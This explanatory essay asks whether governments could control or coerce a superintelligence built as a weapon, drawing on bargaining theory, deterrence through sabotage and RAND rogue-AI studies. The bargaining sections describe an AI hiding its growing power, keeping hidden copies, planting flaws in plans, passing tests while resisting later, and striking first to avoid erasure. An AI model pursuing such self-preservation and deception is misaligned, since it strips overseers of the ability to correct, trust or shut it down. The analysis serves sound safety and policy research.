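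An agent's possible behaviours multiply with each step, so an agent that can choose among ten actions at each of six steps has a million possible sequences. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a paper on companies' use of AI agents, concludes that unaided human oversight of such agents "fails mathematically, not managerially". It says people can respond by amplifying their own capacity, for example with monitoring software, and by reducing the variety of what the agents do. Limiting the agent to three actions at each step would cut the million sequences to 729. The paper says organisations should refuse to deploy agents if any gap remains between human capacity and the agents' variety at its peak.

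The law also applies only to differences that matter to the person in charge. Cutting the power is a single response, but it can deal with a million different states if it works in all of them. So the law does not prove that a superintelligence is uncontrollable. It does imply that restricting a system makes it less useful to a military owner. A superintelligence confined to 729 predictable sequences would be easier to control but unlikely to find the surprising route to victory that the government built it to find.

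In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), a controller's variety includes how often it can intervene and how fast it can react. A power switch that nobody can reach in time therefore adds nothing to the controller's variety. On this reading, Aguirre's slow chief executive lacks variety as well as time.

### Whether a wiser system would refuse to kill

Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google's experimental lab, Google X, agrees with Aguirre that people cannot control AI that is smarter than they are. In an interview with Thought Economics, he said the smartest hacker in the room always finds a way through the defences. But he also sees a hopeful possibility. He considers life the most intelligent thing on Earth and says it creates abundance: "Life does not want to kill the tigers for the deer to survive." In his view, an AI that intelligent might use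 sunlight to make an iPhone from its basic ingredients at almost no cost.

This view leads easily to the idea that a superintelligence would refuse to fight, because a system that could end a shortage by making more of everything would have no reason to kill people for a larger share. According to a Lifeboat Foundation summary of another interview, Gawdat believes that even evil leaders will eventually have to yield control to machines, which could end tyranny.

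However, abundance would remove only some of the reasons for war. Two governments that claim the same province may keep fighting over who rules it even if everyone there is rich. A system with excellent moral judgement might also decide that some wars are right, such as one to stop a massacre. It would then refuse some orders to kill and accept others.

Gawdat himself doesn't think intelligence guarantees kindness. In the same interview, he said an AI asked to solve climate change would start by getting rid of humans if it did not have their interests in mind. He proposes raising AI the way good parents raise children, so that it comes to care about people. But in Pan Macmillan's *Mo Gawdat on the unstoppable growth of artificial intelligence*, he predicts that people will make AI think like soldiers, politicians and corporations. If an army raises an AI, it might well learn to value winning.

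Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the usual reply to the hope that a superintelligence would refuse immoral orders. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. On this view, intelligence helps an agent find ways to reach its goal but does not determine what the goal is. History offers some support, since brilliant scientists and generals have served terrible governments.

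A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that intelligence and morality seem to go together in people because humans evolved in groups, where biological and social pressures favoured moral behaviour. Engineers, by contrast, will optimise AGI for specific objectives, often under commercial competition. Even if they programmed moral rules into it, it might bypass those rules whenever they conflicted with its objective.

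Human Iterations' *No, no, no. What if we’re not doomed that way?* (2019) disputes Bostrom's view and calls him in some sense a moral nihilist, because he does not believe that superintelligence would constrain what an agent thinks it ought to do. Such constraints might exist. A mind that understood the world deeply could also examine its own goals. If its goal was to enlarge one country's territory, it might notice that borders are historical accidents and lose interest in moving them.

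But an agent may have a reason to protect its existing goals. A pacifist would refuse a pill that made him enjoy killing, because he would foresee the deaths. A system devoted to conquest could likewise avoid moral reflection, because it could foresee that such reflection might weaken its devotion. A superintelligence would be certain to refuse to serve a conqueror only if every sufficiently intelligent mind discovered the same moral truths and acted on them. Philosophers have not established either point, and people often do things they know are wrong.

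According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any goal can go with great intelligence. The thesis concerns only what is possible, so it doesn't imply that a superintelligence will have bad goals. Governments that want a weapon can also take some encouragement from it, since the possible goals include doing whatever the president says.

### A system that wants to obey

The best objection to Aguirre's argument about conflict is that a superintelligence whose goal was to do what its owner wanted would serve that owner almost perfectly. It would have no reason to outwit its owner, and it would help people find its own faults and stop when told to.

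*What Success Might Look Like* describes a hypothetical arrangement of this kind. Alice runs a company whose superintelligence, SuperMind, works at a level she cannot understand. A copy named Bob acts as her assistant and carries out her plans. She depends on it completely but still gets what she asks for.

Whether Alice is in control depends on the definition. She fails Aguirre's test of comprehensibility, but Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, which they say people could have without direct control over AI systems. By that definition, Alice may be in control, provided she can still change her mind and get the new result. This definition suits the military question well, because a general who wins the war he ordered has used a weapon even if he never understood it.

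An obedient superintelligence would still need several things to go right:

- The system must want to obey, and not merely to appear obedient. If officers reward an AI in training for reports they like, it may learn to please officers. This looks the same as obedience until it reaches a question whose answer they cannot check.
- Its obedience must survive as it becomes more capable, and also pass to any new systems it designs. Tests of today's agents say little about this.
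- It must understand what its owner means. "Defeat the rival" could describe a blockade, a change of government or the death of millions.
- It must report honestly when nobody can verify the report, and it must ask for instructions at the moments that matter most. Otherwise, a well-meaning system could route around its owner much as the company did in Aguirre's example.

None of these requirements is obviously impossible. But meeting them all would not settle whose orders the system would follow. It might obey the president, the defence ministry, the law or the company that built it, and these can conflict. If it accepted orders from anyone with the right passwords or the president's voice, an enemy could steal the passwords or use an AI to imitate the voice.

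Katzke and Futerman say that guarding against a coup by the few people in command would require giving a superintelligence moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as people want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. A system with such principles would refuse to arrest the legislature. But the principles would also make it less reliable for the government, because it might refuse to start a war that the president considered lawful and it did not.

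### The race as a decision

A government deciding whether to build a superintelligence has to weigh the value of victory against the danger of losing control. Suppose it values victory at 100, a world in which nobody races at 50, and loss of control at −1000. These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to test the case against racing. If *p* is the builder's chance of keeping control, the expected value of building is

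100*p* − 1000(1 − *p*) = 1100*p* − 1000.

Building is better than mutual restraint only if its expected value exceeds 50, which requires a chance of control above about 95 percent. At 90 percent the expected value is −10, so a government would be much better off if nobody built. If the government valued a loss of control at −200, the threshold would fall to about 83 percent, and at −10,000 it would rise to about 99.5 percent.

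The result changes if the rival is certain to build anyway. Suppose the rival has the same chance of control and its victory is worth −100 to the government. Waiting is then worth −100*p* − 1000(1 − *p*). The risk of losing control is the same whoever builds, so it cancels out, and building first is better by 200*p* at any chance of control above zero. With a 10 percent chance, building is worth −890 and waiting is worth −910, so the government would still choose to build.

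As long as the chance of control is below about 95 percent, these payoffs produce the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Above that, building is better whatever the rival does, and the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Their conclusion therefore holds only if both governments have serious doubts about control. They take no position on how likely loss of control is. A government that trusted its engineers too much could start the race by mistake.

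In practice, a government would be unsure whether its rival was going to build a superintelligence. The table shows how likely the rival must be to build one for the government to do better by building first.

| Chance of keeping control | Value of building | Build first if the chance that the rival builds is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −450 | 83% |
| 80% | −120 | 52% |
| 90% | −10 | 25% |
| 95% | 45 | 3% |
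| 97% | 67 | 0% |

Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement, because both sides have so much to lose. The table supports this when control is doubtful. At a 50 percent chance of control, a government should hold back even if it thinks the rival will probably cheat. But at 95 percent, it would need to be about 97 percent sure of the rival's restraint, and few inspection systems could provide that much assurance. Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are much more favourable to cooperation. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state needs to be only about 11 percent sure of its rival's restraint.

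They also give an example in which racing is the better choice. The United States believes it has a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence, and that China will build one with 20 percent probability if it does not. If American leaders consider a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control, building carries a 10 percent risk of disaster and waiting carries a 20 percent risk, so they build. With the invented payoffs in the table they would wait, because 20 percent is below the 25 percent threshold. The choice changes because defeat is valued at −100 in the table and would be −1000 in their example. A government that sees defeat by a rival as no better than the end of humanity will race on much weaker evidence.

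The calculation in favour of building first also assumes that hurrying does not affect safety. Suppose the rival would have a 90 percent chance of keeping control if left to work carefully, but a government rushing to build first would have only a 70 percent chance. Waiting is then worth −190 and building −230, so the government would do better to let its rival win.

The risk of war could make racing an even worse choice. In AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, Katzke and Futerman recall that President Kennedy put the odds of the Cuban Missile Crisis escalating to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. If building a superintelligence carried a 10 percent risk of a war valued at −500, the value of building it would be only 40, less than the 50 from mutual restraint, even if the government were certain to control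 it.

The value of victory also depends on who is judging it. If winning meant that a handful of people could rule their own country without consent, most citizens might rate it below 50. For them, building a superintelligence would then be no better than mutual restraint, even if control were certain. The handful might still rate victory at 100, and they could be the people who decide whether to build.

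## What bargaining theory says about threatening an AI

A government whose superintelligence refused an order could try to coerce it. Political scientists have long used bargaining models to work out when states give in to threats, reach a deal or fight. A few writers have recently applied these models to people and AI.

### Why a deal should beat a fight

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why wars happen when they destroy things that both sides want. In his example, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each person, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

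More generally, let the stake be worth 1, let *p* be side A's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the losses in lives and money that sides A and B would suffer by fighting. Fighting is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Both sides therefore prefer any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to fighting. This range is *a* + *b* wide, so it exists whenever fighting would cause such losses.

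Suppose a government and an AI disagree about who controls a group of data centres, and full control is worth 1 to each. The government has a 0.7 chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is therefore worth 0.6 to the government and 0.2 to the AI, so any deal that gives the government between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves both at least as well off as war would. The government might get 0.8 by threatening war, but if it demanded 0.9, the AI would be left with only 0.1 and would do better to fight.

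The result assumes that neither side likes gambling and that they can divide the stake. Fearon thinks states can usually divide it, if necessary by adding payments or linking the dispute to another issue. An AI that refused an order to conquer a neighbour might still agree to defend the country, so even this seemingly yes-or-no dispute might allow a compromise.

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational leaders might fight anyway. They may have private information about their own strength and a motive to lie about it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal would help both sides but one of them would have reason to break it later.

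### Goldstein's application to AI

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) argues that both problems are especially likely between people and AI. He is writing about AGI systems that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with people's.

Each side needs a fair idea of who would win, and Goldstein gives many reasons why it might not have one. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into its chance of winning a war. Researchers have little insight into how AI systems reach their decisions, and the systems can behave differently outside the conditions they were tested in. There has also been no earlier war between people and AI to learn from. Goldstein expects some leaders to assume that AI will always be docile and therefore that they are certain to win.

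That mistake would be enough to cause a war over the data centres. A government certain of winning would value war at 0.9 and reject anything less. The AI, which knows the government's real chance is 0.7, would concede no more than 0.8. The AI could try to correct the mistake by describing its abilities, but the government might not believe it, because a weak AI would have the same reason to claim to be strong.

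Goldstein's commitment problem comes from how fast AI improves. More data and computing power make AI systems better in a fairly predictable way, but particular abilities can appear suddenly, and AI that improves AI could speed up progress. People therefore have reason to doubt that an AI will keep a deal it made while it was weaker. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that theorists had treated separately. In these cases, there is an agreement both sides prefer to fighting, but they cannot commit to keeping it.

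Some deals would themselves shift power. An AI would become weaker by accepting an off-switch, for example, and stronger by winning the right to improve itself. Goldstein thinks compromise on such matters is unusually difficult, because even a limited right to self-improvement would shift some power to the AI.

### A deal that nobody can keep

A two-year example shows how a commitment problem can lead to war even when both sides know everything. A stake of 1 is available each year. War costs each side 0.1, and the winner of a war this year takes both stakes. People have a 0.7 chance of winning a war this year, but their chance falls to 0.1 next year.

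| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Peace, with people taking everything this year | at most 1.2 | at least 0.8 |
| A 70–30 split that both sides keep for two years | 1.4 | 0.6 |

War this year is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to people. If they wait, the AI would have a 0.9 chance of winning a war next year. That war would be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the AI, so it will accept no less, which leaves people at most 0.2 next year. Even if the AI gives them the whole stake this year, peace is worth only 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 to them, so they attack.

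Both sides would prefer the 70–30 split to this war. But the AI would have to settle for 0.3 next year when it could get 0.8 by fighting, and no court could hold it to its promise. In Fearon's version, the rising side makes the demands, which is worse for people. War next year would be worth nothing to them, so the AI could demand everything, and peace would be worth only 1 to people. Fearon points out that the declining side may start such a war because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

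The AI would much rather wait, because war this year is worth 0.5 to it and peace at least 0.8. If people don't know that it is growing, they have no reason to attack, so it has a strong motive to hide its growth. An AI that expected to stay at its present strength would not give up the whole stake this year, because the 0.3 it would get next year is less than the 0.5 it could expect from war. An AI that expected to grow would gladly accept those terms. People should therefore be suspicious of a very generous offer, and an AI hiding its growth would do best to haggle like one that isn't growing.

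People might attack an AI on suspicion alone, even if it is not growing. Suppose they take 0.7 this year and expect 0.7 next year if the AI is not growing, but at most 0.2 if it is. War is then the better choice for them once they think the chance of growth is more than 20 percent.

Actual leaders may be slower to act. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which is about war between states, argues that governments are unlikely to fight a preventive war over AI because policymakers lack concrete evidence of the coming shift in power and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. The same disbelief could protect an AI from its own government. Leaders who expected the 70–30 split to last would value peace at 1.4 and leave the system running.

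Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities and limits on their growth. Better measurement would help in the dispute over the data centres, where the government overestimates its chances. But in the two-year example it could cause the war, because people attack only if they discover the growth. Powell describes something similar in the 1930s, when Britain became more willing to fight as it became surer that no concession would satisfy Hitler. A limit on growth would address the cause of war in the two-year example, because peace could be worth as much to people as war if their chance of winning next year were at least 0.2. But the AI would have to accept the limit, and it might prefer to grow.

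### When the AI is far stronger

Goldstein excludes systems far more powerful than people because he thinks we would learn little about them from strategic models. He compares the situation to people stepping on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less in a conflict as the gap in power grows.

In the model, there are still deals that both sides prefer to war, but people get almost nothing in any of them. Suppose people have a 1 percent chance of winning, and the AI's losses from fighting would be only 0.001 of the stake, while people's would still be 0.1. The AI would then give up at most 0.011 of the stake to avoid a war. Fighting is worth −0.09 to people, so they would do better to surrender everything. They therefore can't credibly threaten to fight unless surrender would be about as bad for them as losing the war.

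A superintelligence confined to one building, with no allies and no outside connections, might lose a fight with its owner. The owner's threats would be most believable then, but the system would also be least useful in a war. A system that can defeat a nuclear power by itself can probably resist its owner too. If the owner asked a confined system only for weapon designs, it would be trying to force honest advice out of the system without being able to check that advice.

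### What a threat needs in order to work

A threat works only if the target values something the threatener can harm. The target must also believe that the harm will stop if it complies. The threatener has to know whether the target has complied, so the target must not be able to deceive it. Each of these conditions is harder to meet when the target is an AI that can copy itself.

People usually value their own lives, and states value their cities, but an AI pursuing a goal might not care which copy of it does the work. If ten copies share a goal, erasing one removes some labour but leaves nine to continue. A government would have to threaten the goal itself, for example by threatening to destroy a forest that the AI wanted to protect. To do that, it would have to know what the AI wanted, and the AI would have good reason not to reveal it. Goldstein notes that AI systems may have no civilians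 or cities that people could hold hostage. An AI could threaten human cities, though, and some of its data centres might be inside them.

To threaten an AI with destruction, the government would have to be able to reach nearly every copy. Suppose it has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. With one copy, the threat is serious. With 20 copies, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one survives, and with 100 copies survival is almost certain. Knowing where the copies are matters more than the physical means of attack. However, a stored copy can't do anything without a computer to run it. A government that controlled most of the suitable computers could threaten to slow the system down for years, which might matter to a system with urgent goals.

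The hardest part of threatening an AI may be convincing it that the threats will stop if it complies. An AI that gave up its hidden copies would be easier to destroy, and the government could then make further demands or retrain it to want something else. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a similar problem between states, namely how the United States could convince rivals that it would not trample them if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. According to the paper, a credible commitment is difficult if the rivals are very confident that the United States would gain the advantage and want to use it against them, and easier if they are unsure. An AI ordered to help conquer another country might be fairly confident that its owner would use power against it too. Copying also weakens the AI's own promises, because one copy might accept a deal that another doesn't keep.

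The threat might start the fight it was meant to prevent. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which people either trust an AI or strike first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI has no net incentive to fight, the game has both a peaceful and a violent equilibrium. Otherwise, it has only the violent one. Expecting an attack can increase the AI's incentive to fight. Fearon's model explains why an advantage from striking first adds to the danger. If people have a 0.7 chance of winning when they strike first but 0.4 when the AI does, and each side loses 0.1 of the stake's value by fighting, people will attack unless they get at least 0.6 of the stake. The AI will attack if people get more than 0.5, so no division of the stake prevents war. A threat could lead the AI to strike first by warning it of an attack.

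Deception matters most when the demand is for skilled work. A government can see whether an army has left a province as ordered, but if it forces a superintelligence to plan a campaign, it may not discover a deliberate flaw in the plan until the campaign fails. The system could also surrender the copies the government knows about and keep a hidden one.

Copying gives the government one advantage, because it could make its own copies of the AI, threaten them in sealed tests and see how they react. But a copy that recognised the test might give in during it and resist later.

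### Paying an AI instead of threatening it

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose making peace more profitable by giving AGIs the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them. LawAI points out in its summary of the proposal that corporations and nation-states already have such rights.

The proposal starts from a prisoner's dilemma. In its illustrative payoffs, people and an AI each get 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. A promise of peace would not change these payoffs. *Beyond Control*, an essay on the proposal, calls a peace based on such a promise "incredibly fragile" because a slight change in the balance of power could end it.

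Trade could change the payoffs. If trade brought each side another 250 a year for ten years, peace would be worth 5,500, more than a successful surprise attack. Each side would still attack if it expected the other to, because 1,000 is better than nothing, but neither would want to attack a peaceful partner. Similarly, in the two-year example, if the end of trade raised each side's losses from war from 0.1 to 0.15, people would no longer gain by attacking early.

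But trade also makes the AI richer, and it could spend its earnings on computers or weapons. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, call this problem Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave him alone. If earnings from trade cut people's chance of winning a war next year from 0.1 to zero, each side would have to lose 0.2 from fighting to prevent an early attack. Baliga and Sjöström report that a series of short-term deals can sometimes avoid the trap if power grows smoothly with wealth and each side can keep its word for a short time. A sudden jump in an AI's abilities would break the first condition.

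AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, raises further objections, including that people might have nothing to sell. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because its time is better spent on what it does best. But a superintelligence that could easily make more workers by copying itself might have little use for human labour, and might prefer to use the land and energy that people need. The interview also discusses how to tell one AI from another. If a system makes 1,000 copies of itself, a court would have to decide whether they share one bank account and whether all of them must pay for harm done by one.

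Salib and Goldstein say that these rights are "not a panacea" and that catastrophic conflict could still happen. They consider the rights a necessary basis for further law, which might impose duties on AGIs. Their proposal concerns AGI, and a superintelligence that could overpower the courts might have no use for rights that courts enforce. If an AI had these rights, a government that wanted to use it as a weapon would offer it a contract instead of threatening it. The AI could refuse, or a rival state could offer it more.

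### Whether powerful agents settle into coexistence

A broader argument for peace starts from the observation that animals and people with conflicting interests usually cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. People could do great harm to jellyfish but mostly avoid them, and they never think about most plankton. On this view, an AI with its own goals would probably treat people in one of these ways. Greater ability would make it easier for the AI to wipe people out, but also to work around them, so ability alone doesn't make extermination more likely.

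*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) takes the opposite view, that cooperation between unequal partners is unstable. There are good reasons to doubt the comparison with animals. Its examples come from species that survived, and people have driven many others extinct, often by clearing their habitat without intending harm. An AI that ignored people could do the same if it wanted their land or electricity. People protect bees partly because they have no cheap substitute for pollination, but a superintelligence might soon find a substitute for anything people could offer it. It might also avoid people only until removing them became easier. A superintelligence that left people alone would be no more use to the government than one that refused its orders.

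## What planning studies and exercises show about using force against AI

A government can only threaten an AI with force that it could use. Planners have studied two situations. In the first, no superintelligence exists yet, and one state attacks the computers a rival is using to try to build one. In the second, an AI has escaped control and copied itself around the world, and people try to destroy or at least contain it.

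### Sabotage before a superintelligence exists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan for deterrence, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), deals with the first situation. They expect a state that fears a rival's superintelligence project to threaten sabotage, and to attack if the project continues. If each side knows the other can do this, neither should race ahead.

The first step is espionage, to find out how far the rival has got. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI development, and military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on data centres. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, lists the attacks that might follow, from mildest to most severe: cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut cables; the assassination of researchers; missile strikes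 on data centres and power supplies; and nuclear weapons. He thinks China, the attacker in his example, would be much less likely to use the methods near the end of the list.

AI projects are currently easy targets. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most laboratories have lax security and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

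*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone adopts its plan, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). MAIM would add advance warning about which activities would provoke an attack and how the attacks would escalate. Its main aim is to deter fully autonomous AI research, in which large numbers of AI systems design the next generation. A state that expected sabotage if it did this might choose a slower method with more human supervision. Early attacks would be small, leaving time to negotiate, and inspections could eventually replace spying.

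Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that because the aim is prevention, the threat can work even if the victim never learns who carried out the sabotage.

### Red lines, hidden projects and early strikes

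In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford writes that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack crosses an unmistakable red line. AI progress is more gradual. Delaney suggests that the United States could add computing power a little at a time, so that no single addition seemed to justify an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says that proposals to stop AI projects by force also assume there is a level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI.

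Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have never said how destructive it would have to be. No rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. But a rival would gain little from blacking out American cities in peacetime. A state close to superintelligence might gain a great deal by going as far as it could without provoking a response, so it would have more reason to test a vague threat.

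Timing is also in dispute. David Abecassis, another critic, fears that autonomous AI research could produce a superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if necessary. An earlier line would leave more time but forbid more ordinary research, so governments would probably find it harder to accept.

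A state could also protect its project by moving it underground or spreading the training across many sites. Delaney expects this to take so much time and money that the rival might catch up. He points out that people who favour MAIM should want data centres to remain somewhat exposed. They might support building them in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and oppose the strongest cybersecurity. However, weak security would make it easier to steal a finished system, which is the danger Aschenbrenner described, and a rival confident of stealing the system would have less reason to sabotage it.

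Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and colleagues worry that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen but blame the AI race. They say a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that states would fear their rivals' AI even without MAIM, but MAIM could still make an early strike more tempting. If a rival is about to move its computers underground, a state that relies on sabotage has to attack before the move or lose its chance.

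Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 100 to the racing state, halting is worth 0, and sabotage has a 90 percent chance of stopping the project. If the state would lose only the project, racing is still worth 10 on average. Halting becomes the better choice only if failure would leave the state more than about 11 worse off than halting. If sabotage works only half the time, the difference would have to be more than 100. The threat therefore has to involve a further loss, which might come from wasted investment or the danger of a wider war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a determined racer, because it would slow the project and expose the racer's intentions.

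Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that MAIM will slow AI by at least six months. He gets this by multiplying a 70 percent chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that China then attacks effectively, and a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down. Raising each estimate by ten points would give 39 percent, and lowering each by ten would give 15 percent. These are one researcher's judgements about how governments would behave in a situation that none has yet faced.

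Others doubt the whole approach. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) gives MAIM as an example of hype about military AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on resilience, so that it can avoid disaster however AI develops, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

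### Three ways to attack an AI that has escaped

Bombing a data centre does little good once the AI has copied itself elsewhere. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) considers an AI that has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens both humanity and the American government's survival. He examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and any attempt to deter, coerce or persuade the AI. He told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" when they discuss such disasters.

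The first is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon exploded far above the ground produces a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power systems over a wide area. The aim would be to destroy the AI's computers or cut off their electricity. But nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

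An electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions could harm people more than it harms the AI. People would lose electricity and communications when they needed them to fight back, while the AI might restore itself from backups. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option, and that cutting the power would be better wherever the targets are known.

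Delaney rates this weapon more highly, writing that a small number of explosions might set a country's AI development back by years. The two estimates are compatible, because Vermeer counts the explosions needed for a strong pulse everywhere, while a weaker pulse might still bring down a power grid. A pulse could therefore be more effective against a rival's AI project, which needs a huge and steady supply of electricity, than against an AI that only has to survive somewhere, though using it would still be a nuclear attack on the rival.

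The second measure is to shut down the global internet so that the AI could not spread further or coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers interfering with the system that directs traffic between networks, disabling the internet's address book, and physically disconnecting cables and exchange points. No single authority controls the routing of traffic, and most of the largest network operators are probably outside the United States. The address book looks easier to disable because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States, but other computers keep copies of its entries, and a capable AI might not need it. Physical disconnection would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, and some traffic could still travel by satellite or private links.

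A successful internet shutdown would disrupt banking, public safety, traffic control and the systems that run factories and power stations. It would contain the AI but not remove it, so people would still have to find and erase the remaining copies without using the internet.

Vermeer's third measure is to send specialised AI against the escaped system. One version, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. The other, a "hunter/killer" AI, would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. This third measure would damage infrastructure less than the other two, and Vermeer considers it relatively more likely to work. The defenders might also have whole data centres to use, while the rogue AI had to steal its computing power.

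Nobody has built such a system for this purpose. A tightly restricted hunter might lose to a rogue AI that had no restrictions, but a hunter with enough freedom to win might itself escape control. An off-switch would help people remove the hunter afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. The government would therefore have to solve a smaller version of the original problem of making a powerful AI fight for its owner and stop when told to.

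Vermeer suggests combining the measures, but concludes that existing tools may not be effective and that countries need to coordinate before a crisis, which makes prevention extremely important. His finding applies to today's infrastructure, and governments could change some of it, for example by building in ways to disconnect networks quickly. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater reject the idea that a superintelligence would be all-powerful, because it would still be limited by computation and physics. AI companies are building emergency shutdown systems, but according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

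These results are discouraging for a government that wants to coerce its own superintelligence. A threat to erase every copy is hard to believe if the only available methods would probably fail, and even harder to believe if they would also cripple the country making the threat.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Vermeer asked what force might achieve, while a separate RAND project looked at what officials would want to do in such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. RAND designed the sessions to last two hours, with 10 to 16 players acting as the principals of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president. A facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest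 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There are reports of similar attacks worldwide, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss what to recommend to the president. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide, and are taking over factories. The agents' motives are unknown, and they do not communicate.

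The players' recommendations in the first turn depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| An escaped AI | Work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

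The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking China to cooperate closely against an AI. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible for the attack, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

The players also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines without shutting down everything, but they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or how to reach the companies that ran them. They asked for backup systems for essential services and for people who could analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, though many noted that most of those people work for private companies. One group realised that the AI might have compromised the telephone and computer networks they would use to organise a response. In the two runs where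 public messaging came up, players disagreed about whether to encourage citizens to destroy suspicious machines, since the country might need some of those machines to recover.

In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic-pulse weapons. An exercise cannot replace a technical study, because players can propose a pulse without establishing whether it would stop the AI or only black out the country. Vermeer, who co-wrote the exercise report, later found that a pulse would probably be a poor choice.

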